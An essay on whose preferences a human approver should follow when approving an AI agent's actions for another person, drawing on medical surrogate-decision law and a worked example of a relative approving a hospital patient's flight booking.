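# Whose preferences a human approver should apply when approving an agent's actions for someone else

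## The approver, the principal and the decision between them

AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks for people, such as sending email, editing files, booking travel and paying for things. Some of these actions are expensive or hard to reverse, so many agent products can make the agent wait before acting until a human allows or refuses the action. This stopping point is called an approval gate. The principal is the person for whom the agent acts and whose affairs are at stake.

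The approver is usually also the principal. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from agents. They observe that the permission mechanisms used in practice all send the decision to the user. Someone who approves a purchase by their own agent only has to work out what they want.

The decision is harder when the request goes to an approver, a human other than the principal who allows or refuses what the agent proposes. The approver may be a brother, a carer, a colleague or a paid reviewer. They are deciding about somebody else's money or inbox, and it is not obvious whether they should follow what the principal would have chosen, what is good for the principal, the limits of what the principal authorised, or their own judgment.

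Research on AI assistants comes close to this question but mostly doesn't address it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of work on assistants that are built for one user but affect other people, divides the problems of authority into three questions: which principal the assistant represents, whether an approval is valid for that principal, and whether the action stays within the authorised scope. Even when all three are settled, an approver may still not know whether to approve the action.

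### How an action reaches someone else

The product documentation of 2026 contains exceptions to the rule that the user decides. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps. When it needs permission to run a command, it can send the request to approvers whom the owner has listed, and on Discord and Telegram only those people can answer. They can allow the command once, allow it always, or deny it. OpenClaw's manual, *Exec approvals*, states, "The requester does not need to be an approver."

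At work the split is more common and takes several forms. GitHub, which hosts shared code, has a coding agent called Copilot that submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, and another reviewer has to give one. The requester is competent and probably available, so the rule presumably exists to stop anyone from both requesting a change and approving it.

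An employee can build an OpenAI workspace agent, connect it to their own email account and share it with colleagues. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* warns that anyone who can use such an agent may be able to act through those connections as the creator. By default the agent asks for approval before it writes, edits or sends anything. The request presumably goes to the colleague who started the run, but the email goes out from the creator's account. Administrators control which apps and actions agents can use at all, as OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes, so they approve or block whole classes of action without seeing the individual actions.

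An executive's assistant is a more familiar example of an approver. Microsoft's *Use Copilot in shared mailboxes and delegate mailboxes* explains how a delegate, someone with access to another person's mailbox, can have Microsoft's AI read the mail there and draft replies. In summer 2026, Microsoft still listed sending email on the owner's behalf from such a mailbox as a feature missing from the chat version, so the assistant had to send the replies and was therefore their approver, whether or not anyone intended that.

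Other approvers review requests as part of their job. In Microsoft's *Introducing request for information in Copilot Studio agent flows*, an automated workflow pauses, emails a form to designated people, and resumes once they fill it in. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, distinguishes approval by the end user from workflows with their own reviewers. If a reviewer does not respond, the request can pass to a second reviewer or to management. By then the person deciding may know nothing about the principal beyond what is on the screen.

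Third-party approval is most to be expected in families, but the evidence there is thinnest. Families do have approval tools, but mostly for purchases made by a person, as in the next two examples, rather than by an AI agent. The trade magazine HomeCare, in *ShieldCart Offers Free Pilot to Help Families Manage Dementia-Related Online Shopping* (2026), describes a browser extension that ShieldCart co-founder Hanna Miller built for her father, who has dementia and kept ordering the same gifts for his grandchildren. When he clicks to place an order, the details go to a carer's phone, and the carer can place the order or ignore it. Apple's *Approve what your child can purchase and download with Ask to Buy* describes a similar process for parents. Meta's personal agent Muse, one of the year's large consumer launches, is only for people 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal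 AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

*AI Agent for Assisting Commerce Involving Dependent Supervision* (2026) describes a design, not a product, in which an AI agent turns a dependant's wish to buy something into a proposal and sends it to a supervising account for approval. For now, if a relative approves an AI agent's actions, the family has probably set this up by hand in a tool like OpenClaw.

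Asking the principal is not always possible or welcome. The principal may be absent, and even a short absence can matter, because OpenClaw's requests expire after 30 minutes by default, which is less time than most surgeries and many meetings take. Some principals, such as small children or people with advanced dementia, cannot make the decision. Others have handed the task over and would be annoyed by the question, like an executive who gave an assistant the mailbox in order to stop reading the mail.

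The executive picked the assistant and could have told the assistant how to decide, but Miller's father may have done neither. HomeCare advises families to confirm that they have the person's consent or a power of attorney (a legal document that lets one person act for another) before installing the extension.

### What an approver can get wrong

An approver has much less freedom than a friend who offers to book a trip. The friend can look at every flight. The approver sees only the proposal the agent has chosen and answers yes or no. Rejecting an expensive flight does not book the cheap one. The agent may then propose the cheap one, something worse, or nothing.

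Some products are slightly more flexible. One mechanism AWS describes returns the proposed action to the surrounding application, which can change the details before anything runs. Microsoft (2026) listed a feature as in development in September for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, that would let a person approve an action either once or for the rest of the session. But neither a bare yes nor a bare no conveys much information. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish refusing one action from refusing a whole approach, and stop treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the person may just be tired of clicking.

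An approver can fail in three ways: allowing an action the principal did not want, refusing one the principal did want, or taking too long to decide.

Designers worry most about wrongly allowing an action. According to AWS, this happens when humans have to review every action and start to rubber-stamp. It also happens when the request shows only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data or the likely consequences, so the review becomes a formality. AWS advises saving human attention for risky steps. As a baseline, an agent can read information freely, a single reviewer approves low-risk changes, and financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders require stricter approval.

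Wrongly refusing an action gets less attention than wrongly approving one, probably because refusal looks like caution. The principal can see a bad purchase on a bank statement, but will not notice a good purchase that was refused unless they knew to expect it.

Delay does harm even when the approver eventually makes the right decision. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that automated tests on Copilot's code wait for a human to click a button because the tests may have access to secrets, and that the wait makes it slower to find out whether the code is good. GitHub therefore let administrators turn off the approval requirement. Delay also tends to turn into refusal. OpenClaw treats a request that nobody answers in time as denied, and AWS says that the safe fallback after a timeout is typically to block the operation.

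The approver seldom bears the consequences of a wrong decision. At least until someone complains, a carer who wrongly blocks an order loses nothing, and neither does a reviewer who approves a bad payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, found effects on third parties clearly visible in 30 of the artifacts it examined, yet those third parties rarely received notice or had a way to challenge the act. It concludes that the person who grants permission is often not the person who needs a remedy.

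What counts as an error in this list, though, depends on what "wanted" means. It can mean what the principal would have picked, what the principal would be glad of in a year, or what the principal signed off on. The same approval can be a mistake under one meaning and correct under another, so nobody can count an approver's errors without first deciding which meaning the approver should have used.

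### The order that medicine uses

Doctors and families have dealt with this problem for decades. A surrogate is a person, usually next of kin, who makes medical decisions for a patient who cannot. According to US figures cited in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2020), at least 70% of deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

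The usual ethical framework, as they describe it, puts the standards in an order:

1. If the patient left an advance directive, a statement made while capable of how they want to be treated, the surrogate follows it.
2. Without a directive, the surrogate uses substituted judgment and decides as the patient would have decided.
3. When the surrogate knows little about the patient's preferences, the best interests standard takes over, and the surrogate chooses whatever offers the best outcome.

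The order runs from the patient's own words, to evidence about the patient, to no particular evidence. In practice, UK legislation combines substituted judgment with best interests, and Batteux and colleagues report that American states are moving towards best interests. Substituted judgment is under pressure partly because of doubts about whether surrogates can predict what patients want.

It would be a mistake to apply the order to agents unchanged, because two things are usually different. First, an approver can often reach the principal. Unlike an unconscious patient on a ventilator, most people who use agents can be reached by phone, so an approver who guesses at their wishes has often skipped the easier step of asking them. Second, the principal can often say afterwards whether the decision was right. A patient who dies after the family withdraws treatment cannot do this, but a principal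 who finds an order wrongly cancelled can complain, explain, and choose a different approver next time.

Neither difference holds everywhere, and the dementia case shows how both can disappear. Miller's father sees a mock checkout and a mock confirmation page, so shopping seems unchanged to him. Miller values this because, as she told HomeCare, she was able to intervene "in a way that he couldn't feel it." That may well be the kindest option, given how painful the confrontations had been, but he cannot object to a refusal he does not know about. A carer who reviews purchases this way is in nearly the same position as a surrogate in intensive care, though the stakes are lower.

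### Ruth's flight home

One small case illustrates most of the disagreement between the standards. Ruth is in hospital, and her agent is arranging her journey home. Her brother Daniel approves the agent's actions. The agent proposes a non-refundable direct flight for $600, while a connecting flight would cost $350. Ruth's doctor says either flight is safe. Ruth has always paid extra to avoid connections, but she has little savings and once wrote down a spending limit of $500. Daniel never pays for comfort himself.

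| What Daniel goes by | The fact that decides it | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| What Ruth would choose | She has always paid to avoid connections | Approve |
| What is good for Ruth | Thin savings, and both flights are safe | Refuse |
| What Ruth authorised | The fare is $100 over her limit | Refuse |
| What Daniel would choose | He never pays for comfort | Refuse |

Under medicine's order, Daniel's decision depends on what Ruth meant by her written limit. If the limit works like an advance directive, it comes first, and Daniel refuses before asking what she likes. If she meant it only as the point at which the agent must stop and check with a human, she left no instruction about this flight, so Daniel moves on to substituted judgment and approves. Salerno and colleagues point to this gap when they ask for systems that separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

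The refusals in the table are also largely unrelated. In particular, Ruth's interests and Daniel's own taste both favor refusing the flight only by coincidence. Daniel could turn it down and sincerely say he was protecting her savings when he was only applying his own habits to her trip. To tell the two reasons apart, one would have to change the facts. If Ruth had plenty of money, her interests would give Daniel little reason to refuse, and if he still did, he would be refusing for his own reasons. If Daniel loved direct flights and still refused, her savings would be a more believable reason.

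Each kind of error does harm here too. If Daniel wrongly approves, Ruth spends $250 more than she needed to and cannot get it back. If he wrongly refuses, she has to change planes on the way home from hospital, assuming the agent books the cheaper flight at all. If he waits until the evening to decide, the fare may be gone.

If Ruth is awake and has her phone, Daniel can call her, which mostly settles the question. The question remains if she is asleep or sedated, or if she has told him she does not want to hear another word about flights. She can still judge his choice once she is home, though most surrogates never get such a verdict. If she says he should have paid for the direct flight, that is good evidence that he misjudged what she would have chosen. Someone who thinks he was there to protect her interests could reply that she is $250 better off, and her complaint would not prove them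 wrong.

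## Substituted judgment: approve what the principal would approve

Daniel's most natural reason to approve the $600 flight is that Ruth would buy it herself. A surrogate who reasons this way is using substituted judgment. In *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, a doctoral thesis on medical surrogates, Broström (2007) observes that people seem to reason this way all the time in ordinary life, though he admits his evidence is anecdotal.

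*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) splits the standard into two parts. One is a counterfactual question about what the person would decide here and now if they were able to. The other is the moral claim that the stand-in ought to do whatever the person would decide. Someone can have an answer to the question without accepting the claim, and vice versa. Daniel may be certain that Ruth would buy the direct flight and still doubt that he should buy it for her. Or he may want to do what she would do but have no idea what that is.

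### From family money to ventilators

The substituted judgment standard began in cases about property. According to Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, English courts of the early nineteenth century could spend an incapacitated person's money only for that person's own benefit. They couldn't help a needy relative, even when the person would clearly have wanted to, so they began to ask what the person would have done with the money. Broström recounts that the courts sometimes wanted evidence of what this particular person would have given, and at other times asked what any reasonable person in that position would have given. The second test took hardly any evidence and left more room for abuse, since the relatives were asking for the money.

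The best-known medical case is *In Re Quinlan*, which the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided in 1976. Karen Ann Quinlan was 21 when she stopped breathing for at least two fifteen-minute periods and suffered severe brain damage. Her doctors saw no reasonable possibility that she would regain awareness, and her father asked for authority to have her respirator disconnected. The court imagined her "miraculously lucid" for an interval, aware of her condition and about to return to it, and had no doubt that she could then refuse the respirator. It concluded that her guardian and family could refuse for her if, in their best judgment, she would have refused. Her doctors and a hospital ethics committee also had to agree that she would not regain awareness.

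The judgment's weak point is its evidence of what Karen would choose. The court heard testimony about her earlier conversations with friends but found it insufficient. It then put the question to her family and added that most people in her situation would make the same choice for themselves, so a decision meant to be Karen's rested partly on what people in general want.

A year later, the highest court in Massachusetts tried to separate the two in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977). Joseph Saikewicz had a profound intellectual disability, had never been able to communicate much, and had a fatal leukaemia. Chemotherapy might have given him extra weeks or months, but it would have made him suffer, and doctors expected to have to restrain him during it. The court thought the fact that most patients accept chemotherapy had no direct bearing on what Saikewicz would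 choose, because they know what the pain is for and he never would. It adopted a subjective test, based on "the wants and needs of the individual involved". The test asked what he would decide if he were competent but took into account that he was in fact incompetent and would remain so. The court applied this test and upheld the decision to withhold treatment.

It is hard to see how anyone could know the answer. Saikewicz had never been competent, so he had no earlier choices to go by, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* notes that the standard does not seem to apply to such patients. The court's description of his likely fear and confusion is convincing mostly as an account of how the treatment would affect him. The approver for a four-year-old's agent is in a similar position. They may know exactly what the child likes, but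 the child has never made a considered decision about money that they could follow.

### The case from autonomy

Substituted judgment follows a choice that nobody has made, and the usual justification is autonomy, a person's right to run their own life. The court in *Saikewicz* recommended the standard for its "straightforward respect for the integrity and autonomy of the individual", and supported it with an argument from equality. A competent patient may refuse a treatment that most people would accept. If incompetent patients always had to undergo what others thought good for them, they would have fewer rights than everyone else when they were least able to complain.

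Phillips and Wendler make a related point about Alzheimer's disease. Everyone defers to a patient's decisions until the day she loses the ability to decide. It would be strange if her values stopped counting the next day, since she is still the same woman and it is still her life.

Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock connect the standard to advance directives in *Deciding for Others* (1990). When a person has named a stand-in in advance, people respect the appointment because they respect the person's self-determination. In a passage that Broström quotes, Buchanan and Brock think the same respect suggests that the stand-in should try to decide as the person would. Their argument suits a chosen approver well. An executive who hands a mailbox to an assistant presumably still expects replies that the executive would send.

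The argument is strongest when a choice doesn't benefit the principal in any narrow sense. Suppose Ruth's agent proposes to send her nephew $50 for his birthday, as she does every year. She gets nothing for it and has little to spare. Daniel should still approve it, because it is her money and this is how she chooses to spend it. The English courts faced the same problem with needy relatives. People often spend money on gifts, or on hobbies that others find pointless, and an approver who blocked everything without a clear benefit would soon prevent Ruth from living as she chooses.

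The main objection is that a hypothetical choice lacks most of what makes a real one worth respecting. *Is Hypothetical Consent a Substitute for Actual Consent?* (Broström and Johansson, 2007) addresses this question, and Broström's thesis reviews the usual reasons for letting others decide for themselves. Deciding develops people's judgment, feels good, and makes them answerable for the result, and they usually know their own interests best. All of this may be true when Ruth picks a flight, but she has not decided anything when Daniel works out which flight she would pick.

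Phillips and Wendler accept much of this. They separate liberty, which means that others do not interfere with your decisions, from living by your own values. Liberty is no guide to treating an unconscious patient who left no instructions, because hospital staff could avoid interfering with him by leaving him on a trolley in the corridor, which would not be respectful. But they can still treat him in a way that fits how he wanted his life to go. Some critics are not persuaded that this is worth as much as a real decision, though Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* reports that even sceptics in the field are reluctant to give the idea up.

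How much the objection matters at an approval gate depends on how the approver got the job. If Ruth told Daniel, "Just do what I'd do," he is carrying out her own choice when he approves what he predicts she would approve, and the objection is much weaker. If an administrator assigned a reviewer Ruth has never met, that reviewer cannot claim her consent in any form.

Broström also sketches a different justification, in which substituted judgment shows respect by taking the patient's point of view seriously. On this account, a surrogate who honestly tries and gets the answer wrong has not harmed the patient merely by getting it wrong. That may comfort a family at a deathbed, but it suits an approval gate poorly, because Ruth has to sit in whatever seat Daniel approves, even if he honestly tried to judge what she would want.

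### What the approver has to hold fixed

The other objection, made by Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) in *What the patient would have decided*, is that the standard as people usually state it has no definite content. "If competent" does not specify how competent the imagined patient is, what she believes, what mood she is in, or what is going on around her. As Broström summarises the options, the surrogate could imagine the patient on the last day she was competent, at the height of her powers, acting in character, or deciding under better conditions than she ever had. These can give different answers, and the phrase "what she would have decided" does not specify which one to use.

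Some critics have also raised the more technical puzzle that the standard, taken literally, seems to recommend not treating a stroke patient. If she were competent, she would presumably not have had the stroke, and would not want medicine for it. The judges in both American cases had already avoided this problem by specifying that Karen's prognosis does not change and that Saikewicz knows he is incompetent. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, allow that philosophers may be able to avoid the puzzle with the logic of possible worlds, but someone still has to decide what else to hold fixed.

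Daniel has this problem too. He could imagine Ruth calmly comparing fares at her kitchen table, or as she is today, tired, frightened and ready to pay almost anything to get home. He could also imagine her reading either the agent's one-line summary or the full fare rules.

At an approval gate, whether Ruth would approve a proposal can also depend on what happens if it is refused. Suppose the agent proposes the $350 connecting flight. Ruth would refuse it if the agent would propose the direct flight next, but she would take it if it were the last seat home that day. Daniel can't answer "Would Ruth approve this?" until he knows or assumes what a refusal leads to, and the request on his screen may not include that information.

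The standard still works for many decisions, because every reasonable way of filling in the details gives the same result. Ruth would send her nephew the $50 whether she was tired or rested, in hospital or at home. In closer cases the details matter, and the approver needs a rule for choosing them.

Broström thinks the surrogate should ask what the patient would decide if she knew the relevant facts, had thought the matter through and was not under undue pressure from others, rather than what she would decide under realistic conditions. He also warns against confusing the standard for a right decision with the method for reaching it. Even if the right decision is whatever a well-informed Ruth would choose, Daniel might reach it more often by following a simple rule than by imagining her choice, depending on how well he predicts her.

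### Following values instead of a predicted choice

Some ethicists would rather not ask the counterfactual question. In 2010 Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder proposed a model called "substituted interests". As Phillips and Wendler describe it, the surrogate looks for what is best for this particular patient, given her own values and wishes. Sulmasy and Snyder see little point in preserving autonomy the patient can no longer exercise. They treat even an advance directive as evidence about her interests, whereas the usual order treats it as an instruction. On their approach, Daniel would treat Ruth's $500 limit as evidence of how much she cares about her savings, and weigh it against her years of buying direct flights. The proposal was untested when they made it, and they wrote that its effects on patients and families "will need to be studied", according to Relias Media's *Surrogate model focuses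 on substituted interests*.

Phillips and Wendler redefine substituted judgment. Under their endorsed life approach, the surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued for herself, including the effect she wanted to have on other people. Directives still take priority. Asking what the patient would choose remains a useful rule of thumb, because people mostly choose in line with their values, but the surrogate should not follow it when the patient would choose against her values.

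Their main example is a patient who always refused injections and now, unconscious, needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused for religious reasons, the surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. If she refused because of a fear of needles that she regretted and thought baseless, her refusals are no reason to withhold the drug. Another example is a man who loved his family but got angry and ignored their interests under the stress of medical decisions, then apologised every time. A surrogate who decided as he would have would repeat the behaviour he was sorry for. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) found a similar worry in the debate over software that predicts patients' choices, namely that fear or family pressure can lead people to choose against their core values.

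Phillips and Wendler point out that a person's values often do not settle which of several options to take, as when someone picks between five favourite restaurants, and that a surrogate then has no correct answer to find. An approver sees one proposal at a time. Under this approach, if the agent picks an aisle seat and Ruth's values don't favour any particular seat, Daniel can approve it without working out whether she would have taken the window.

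An approver can too easily dismiss any choice they dislike by saying "she didn't really value that." Phillips and Wendler guard against this by requiring that the regret be the patient's own. If Ruth avoids connections because she likes to arrive rested, Daniel should respect that preference. Suppose instead that she has dreaded connections since missing one twenty years ago, and says the fear is silly and she wishes she could get rid of it. Then her habit is a weaker reason to spend an extra $250.

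Ruth's fear would still be some reason against a flight with a transfer. Unlike the patient in the needle case, who is unconscious when the antibiotics are needed, Ruth will be awake in the transfer airport, and her fear will be just as unpleasant even if she disowns it. The court in *Saikewicz* counted the fear that treatment would cause as a reason against treatment, and Daniel should count Ruth's fear too.

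### Three meanings of "Ruth would approve"

When Daniel says that Ruth would approve, he could mean that she would say yes knowing only what she knew when she last thought about the trip, or that she would say yes if she also knew what he knows. He could also mean that she would let it pass when she found out, without wishing he had stopped it.

These often agree, but a few more facts can make them disagree. Ruth expects to go home on Friday, but a doctor has just told Daniel that it may be Sunday. Daniel has also read that the railway line she always takes from her home airport is closed this weekend. The airline also sells a bundle of extras, mainly priority boarding and a bigger bag, next to a countdown to the end of the offer.

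| The agent proposes | Knowing what she knew | Knowing what Daniel knows | Would she put up with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The $600 non-refundable direct flight on Friday | Approve | Refuse | Probably not, if she loses the fare |
| The $350 connecting flight, with the direct one still on sale | Refuse | Refuse | Yes |
| A $40 taxi from the airport | Refuse | Approve | Yes |
| The $80 bundle of extras | Approve | Approve | Yes |

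The informed version is clearly better on questions of plain fact. If Ruth doesn't know about a railway closure, it doesn't help her for Daniel to decide as if he didn't know either. Phillips and Wendler say much the same about a patient who often misjudged probabilities. In their view, his surrogate has no reason to misunderstand the risks just because he would have.

The uninformed version has one advantage: Ruth's past bookings are evidence of what she does with the information she usually has, and there is no such record for decisions made with Daniel's information. Daniel may also stretch "if she knew what I know" from the railway line to his belief that paying for comfort is a waste, which he thinks of as something he knows. A reasonable limit is to add only facts that Ruth would accept as facts if he told her, and to leave her priorities as they are. Often he could tell her in one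 text message, in which case he should probably send it and let her decide.

What Ruth would put up with is a much lower standard. She would put up with most of what a competent agent proposes, so an approver who uses this test will say yes to nearly everything. That does little harm when the request is for an aisle seat. But she might not mind one unexpected $40 charge and be furious at the tenth, and an approver who judges each request separately will not notice the total. Ruth may also forgive her brother for things she would complain about if a paid reviewer had done them.

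Ruth's verdict afterwards is better evidence than her silence, though the outcome can distort it. Broström mentions a possible forward-looking standard, on which a surrogate should make the decision the patient will later ratify, and says that to his knowledge nobody has seriously developed it. When approving an agent's actions, Daniel can try this standard by asking Ruth once she is home. But if the direct flight sat on the runway for five hours, she may say she wishes she had taken the other one. Daniel needs to know whether she would want him to decide the same way next time, with the same information.

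The bundle of extras in the last row is the hardest case for all three readings, because each supports approval and Daniel should still refuse. Ruth has bought the bundle on her last three trips, and after each one she complained to him that the clock had rushed her into it again. She already knows the clock is a trick, so she would still buy the bundle if she had more facts. To justify refusing, Daniel has to imagine what she would choose with time to think and no clock, which is close to the good conditions that Broström favours, or go by how she wants to spend her money, as Phillips and Wendler would. Her own complaints give him decent evidence for doing so.

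He has no such evidence about direct flights. He may think that Ruth makes a $250 mistake every time she books one, but she has never regretted it, and neither more information nor more time to think would change her mind. If he refuses the direct flight, he can't say that she would have wanted him to. He would have to argue that, with so little in the bank, she is better off on the cheaper flight whether or not she would choose it.

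## Best interests: approve what is good for the principal

Under the best interests standard, Daniel chooses what is good for Ruth, so he may refuse the $600 flight even if he is certain she would buy it. In medicine, this standard usually comes last, but English law applies it more widely, and some surrogates prefer it to guessing what the patient would have said.

Daniel's case for refusing so far is that Ruth has little savings and both flights are safe, which doesn't show that the cheaper flight is better for her. The $250 matters to her only because of what it will buy or the worry it will spare her, and a comfortable trip home from hospital is one of the things people save for. To compare that comfort with what else the money could do for her, Daniel needs some view of what makes Ruth's life go well.

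### What "good for Ruth" could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses "well-being" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person, which can differ from what is morally good. Ruth's $50 for her nephew may be kind of her and good for him without being good for her. Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of well-being into three families is now standard, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive scheme.

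On hedonistic theories, the best option is the one that makes a person's life happiest. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures and pains mainly by how intense they are and how long they last. Daniel would compare a few bad hours in a transfer airport with the worry or lost enjoyment from having $250 less for months. The connecting flight may well be better for Ruth if she checks her bank balance every night, but the direct flight is probably better if she rarely thinks about money.

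On desire-fulfilment theories, the best option for Ruth is the one that best fulfils her desires over her whole life. Applying this standard is close to substituted judgment, but Daniel would also count desires that Ruth may not have in mind when she books. If she hopes to visit a friend in spring and $250 would pay for most of that trip, the cheaper flight may give her more of what she herself wants.

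Objective list theories hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. If Daniel adds financial security to the list, he has a reason to refuse actions that threaten it, whatever Ruth prefers. A protective relative may find this approach appealing, but it lets the relative decide what belongs on the list.

The theories also disagree about Miller's father, who sees a mock confirmation page when his carer ignores an order. On a hedonistic theory he loses nothing, because he feels just as satisfied as if the gift were on its way. A well-known objection to hedonism involves an imaginary machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. Many people say they would not plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. Miller's father presumably wants his grandchildren to have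 presents. That wish is already satisfied when he orders the fifth copy of the same gift, but not when he orders a present for a new grandchild's first birthday. A carer who goes only by his mood would miss this difference.

### The checklist in the Mental Capacity Act

Courts and legislatures have mostly avoided choosing between these theories. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) governs decisions in England and Wales for people who cannot make them themselves. According to its explanatory notes, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves "best interests" undefined because it has to cover such a wide range of decisions. Section 4 instead sets out what the decision-maker must do. As Parliament enacted it, the main steps are:

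1. Do not decide merely on the basis of the person's age, appearance, condition or behaviour.
2. Consider all the relevant circumstances, meaning those the decision-maker knows about and could reasonably regard as relevant.
3. Consider whether the person is likely to regain the ability to decide, and when.
4. Let the person take part as fully as is practicable, and help them to do so.
5. Consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while capable, and the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably influence them.
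6. Where practicable and appropriate, consult anyone the person has named, their carers and others interested in their welfare, and anyone with legal authority to act for them.

Under a separate rule for life-sustaining treatment, the decision-maker must not be motivated by a desire to bring about the person's death. Someone who takes these steps and reasonably believes the decision is in the person's best interests has complied with the section, even if the decision turns out badly.

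Suppose Ruth is sedated when the flight request arrives. Under the third step, Daniel should wait if she will be awake this evening and the fare will still be available. If the fare is about to expire, he has to consider her written $500 limit and her years of choosing direct flights, and perhaps phone the friend who helps with her accounts. Section 4 doesn't say how much weight to give each of these, so two careful relatives could both comply with it and reach opposite answers.

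Once Ruth can decide for herself, the Act gives Daniel no power to overrule her for her own good. Under the Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show that someone is unable to decide. Most people who use agents can decide for themselves, so an approver who wants to protect such a principal from herself needs some other justification, such as her request for that protection. In hospital, though, temporary incapacity is common. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when key medical decisions came up.

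The official online text of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* includes all changes known to be in force by 16 June 2026 and carries a notice that others may follow.

### Conroy's three tests

American courts turned to best interests when they lacked enough evidence for substituted judgment. *In re Conroy* (1985), a Supreme Court of New Jersey case, concerned Claire Conroy, an 84-year-old nursing home resident who could not speak or leave her bed and was fed through a tube in her nose. Her nephew and guardian, Thomas Whittemore, wanted the tube removed. He had known her for over fifty years and testified that she feared doctors and would never have allowed the tube. She died with it in place while the case was on appeal, but the court ruled anyway because the same question was likely to come up again.

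The court allowed a guardian to stop life-sustaining treatment for a patient like Conroy, who would probably die within about a year even with treatment, if the case met any of three tests.

| Test | Evidence about her wishes | Evidence about her welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Clear proof that she would have refused the treatment | The medical facts she would have needed to make an informed choice |
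| Limited-objective | Some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused | Unavoidable pain, and burdens that markedly outweigh the benefits of living on |
| Pure-objective | None, provided she never asked to be kept alive despite any pain | The same imbalance, with recurring pain so severe that treatment would be inhumane |

A guardian needs more evidence of the patient's suffering when he knows less about her wishes. The court thought it "naive to pretend" that a guardian without adequate proof of those wishes was exercising her right to decide for herself.

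Whittemore's evidence about his aunt's wishes was strong enough for the limited-objective test but not for the subjective one. His evidence about her pain was too weak for either objective test. The court listed what he should have tried to find out, including her moral and religious beliefs, how she had reacted to her sisters' deaths, whether the feeding hurt, and whether there were other ways to feed her. It also admitted that it had been wrong in *Quinlan* to disregard what Karen had told her friends.

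Justice Handler, dissenting in part, agreed that autonomy was little help for a patient whose wishes nobody knew, but he criticized the objective tests for measuring her interests by pain. Doctors can relieve most pain, so under these tests the tube would nearly always stay in, even for someone who hated dependence or having strangers handle her body. The majority kept the tests narrow because it feared that if guardians could decide whose life was worth living, isolated and disabled people would be at risk.

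An approver who looks at a price can make the mistake that Handler described. Daniel sees the price on the screen, so a refusal that saves $250 looks like a benefit to Ruth. He has to remember to count her relief at not having to change planes, which the screen doesn't show.

He also lacks the court's fallback, which was to preserve life when the evidence was unclear. Wrongly refusing a non-refundable fare is usually safer than wrongly approving it, because Ruth keeps her money. But if it is the last seat home, she may have to pay for a hotel, and it is no longer obvious which mistake is safer.

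### Aintree and the patient's point of view

In *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court moved the best interests test much closer to what the person wants. David James, a musician in his late sixties, had spent months in critical care and could not breathe for long without help. He had severe brain damage, but he recognised his family and seemed to enjoy their visits. His hospital asked for declarations that it could withhold three treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family objected because he had been determined to beat cancer, and they thought he would feel the same about this.

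The first judge refused the declarations. He said that "recovery" did not have to mean full health and could mean a quality of life that James himself would think worthwhile. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision. One of its judges held that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests, and another asked what a reasonable person would want. James died ten days after the appeal hearing.

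The Supreme Court unanimously preferred the first judge's approach, though it accepted the Court of Appeal's result because James had deteriorated sharply by then. Lady Hale wrote that decision-makers must consider a patient's welfare in the widest sense, including social and psychological welfare, and try to put themselves in his place. She rejected the reasonable-person test because the purpose was to see matters from this patient's point of view. But his wishes were not necessarily decisive, because "we cannot always have what we want," and she wrote that his earlier views might have changed under the strain of his illness.

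Lady Hale's simplest example was that giving a patient food he dislikes cannot be in his best interests when equally nutritious food is available. Likewise, if two seats cost the same and Ruth likes the aisle, the aisle seat is better for her. Choosing between the two flights is harder because they differ by $250, but Daniel can no longer treat her dislike of connections as irrelevant to her good. He couldn't refuse the more expensive flight just because she has little saved and both are safe. He would have to explain why the money matters more to Ruth's life than a journey she has always been willing to pay for.

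The court also insisted on asking whether it was in James's interests to *give* the treatment, because treating someone without consent is what needs justifying. At an approval gate, it is less clear which choice needs justifying. Spending Ruth's money needs some justification, but she asked the agent to get her home, so blocking the booking interferes with her plans too. Daniel should refuse only for a reason that concerns Ruth, not just because he feels the agent hasn't proved its case.

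### When following her wishes would harm her

The best-interests standard helps when nobody knows the person's wishes. An approver for a four-year-old's agent can at least ask what will keep the child safe and happy. The standard also helps when wishes are out of date. Suppose a lifelong vegetarian now has advanced dementia and happily eats ham sandwiches whenever he visits his daughter, and his grocery agent proposes to order ham. Ten years ago he would have been appalled, so under substituted judgment his daughter should probably refuse. If she asks what is good for him now, she has a decent reason to approve.

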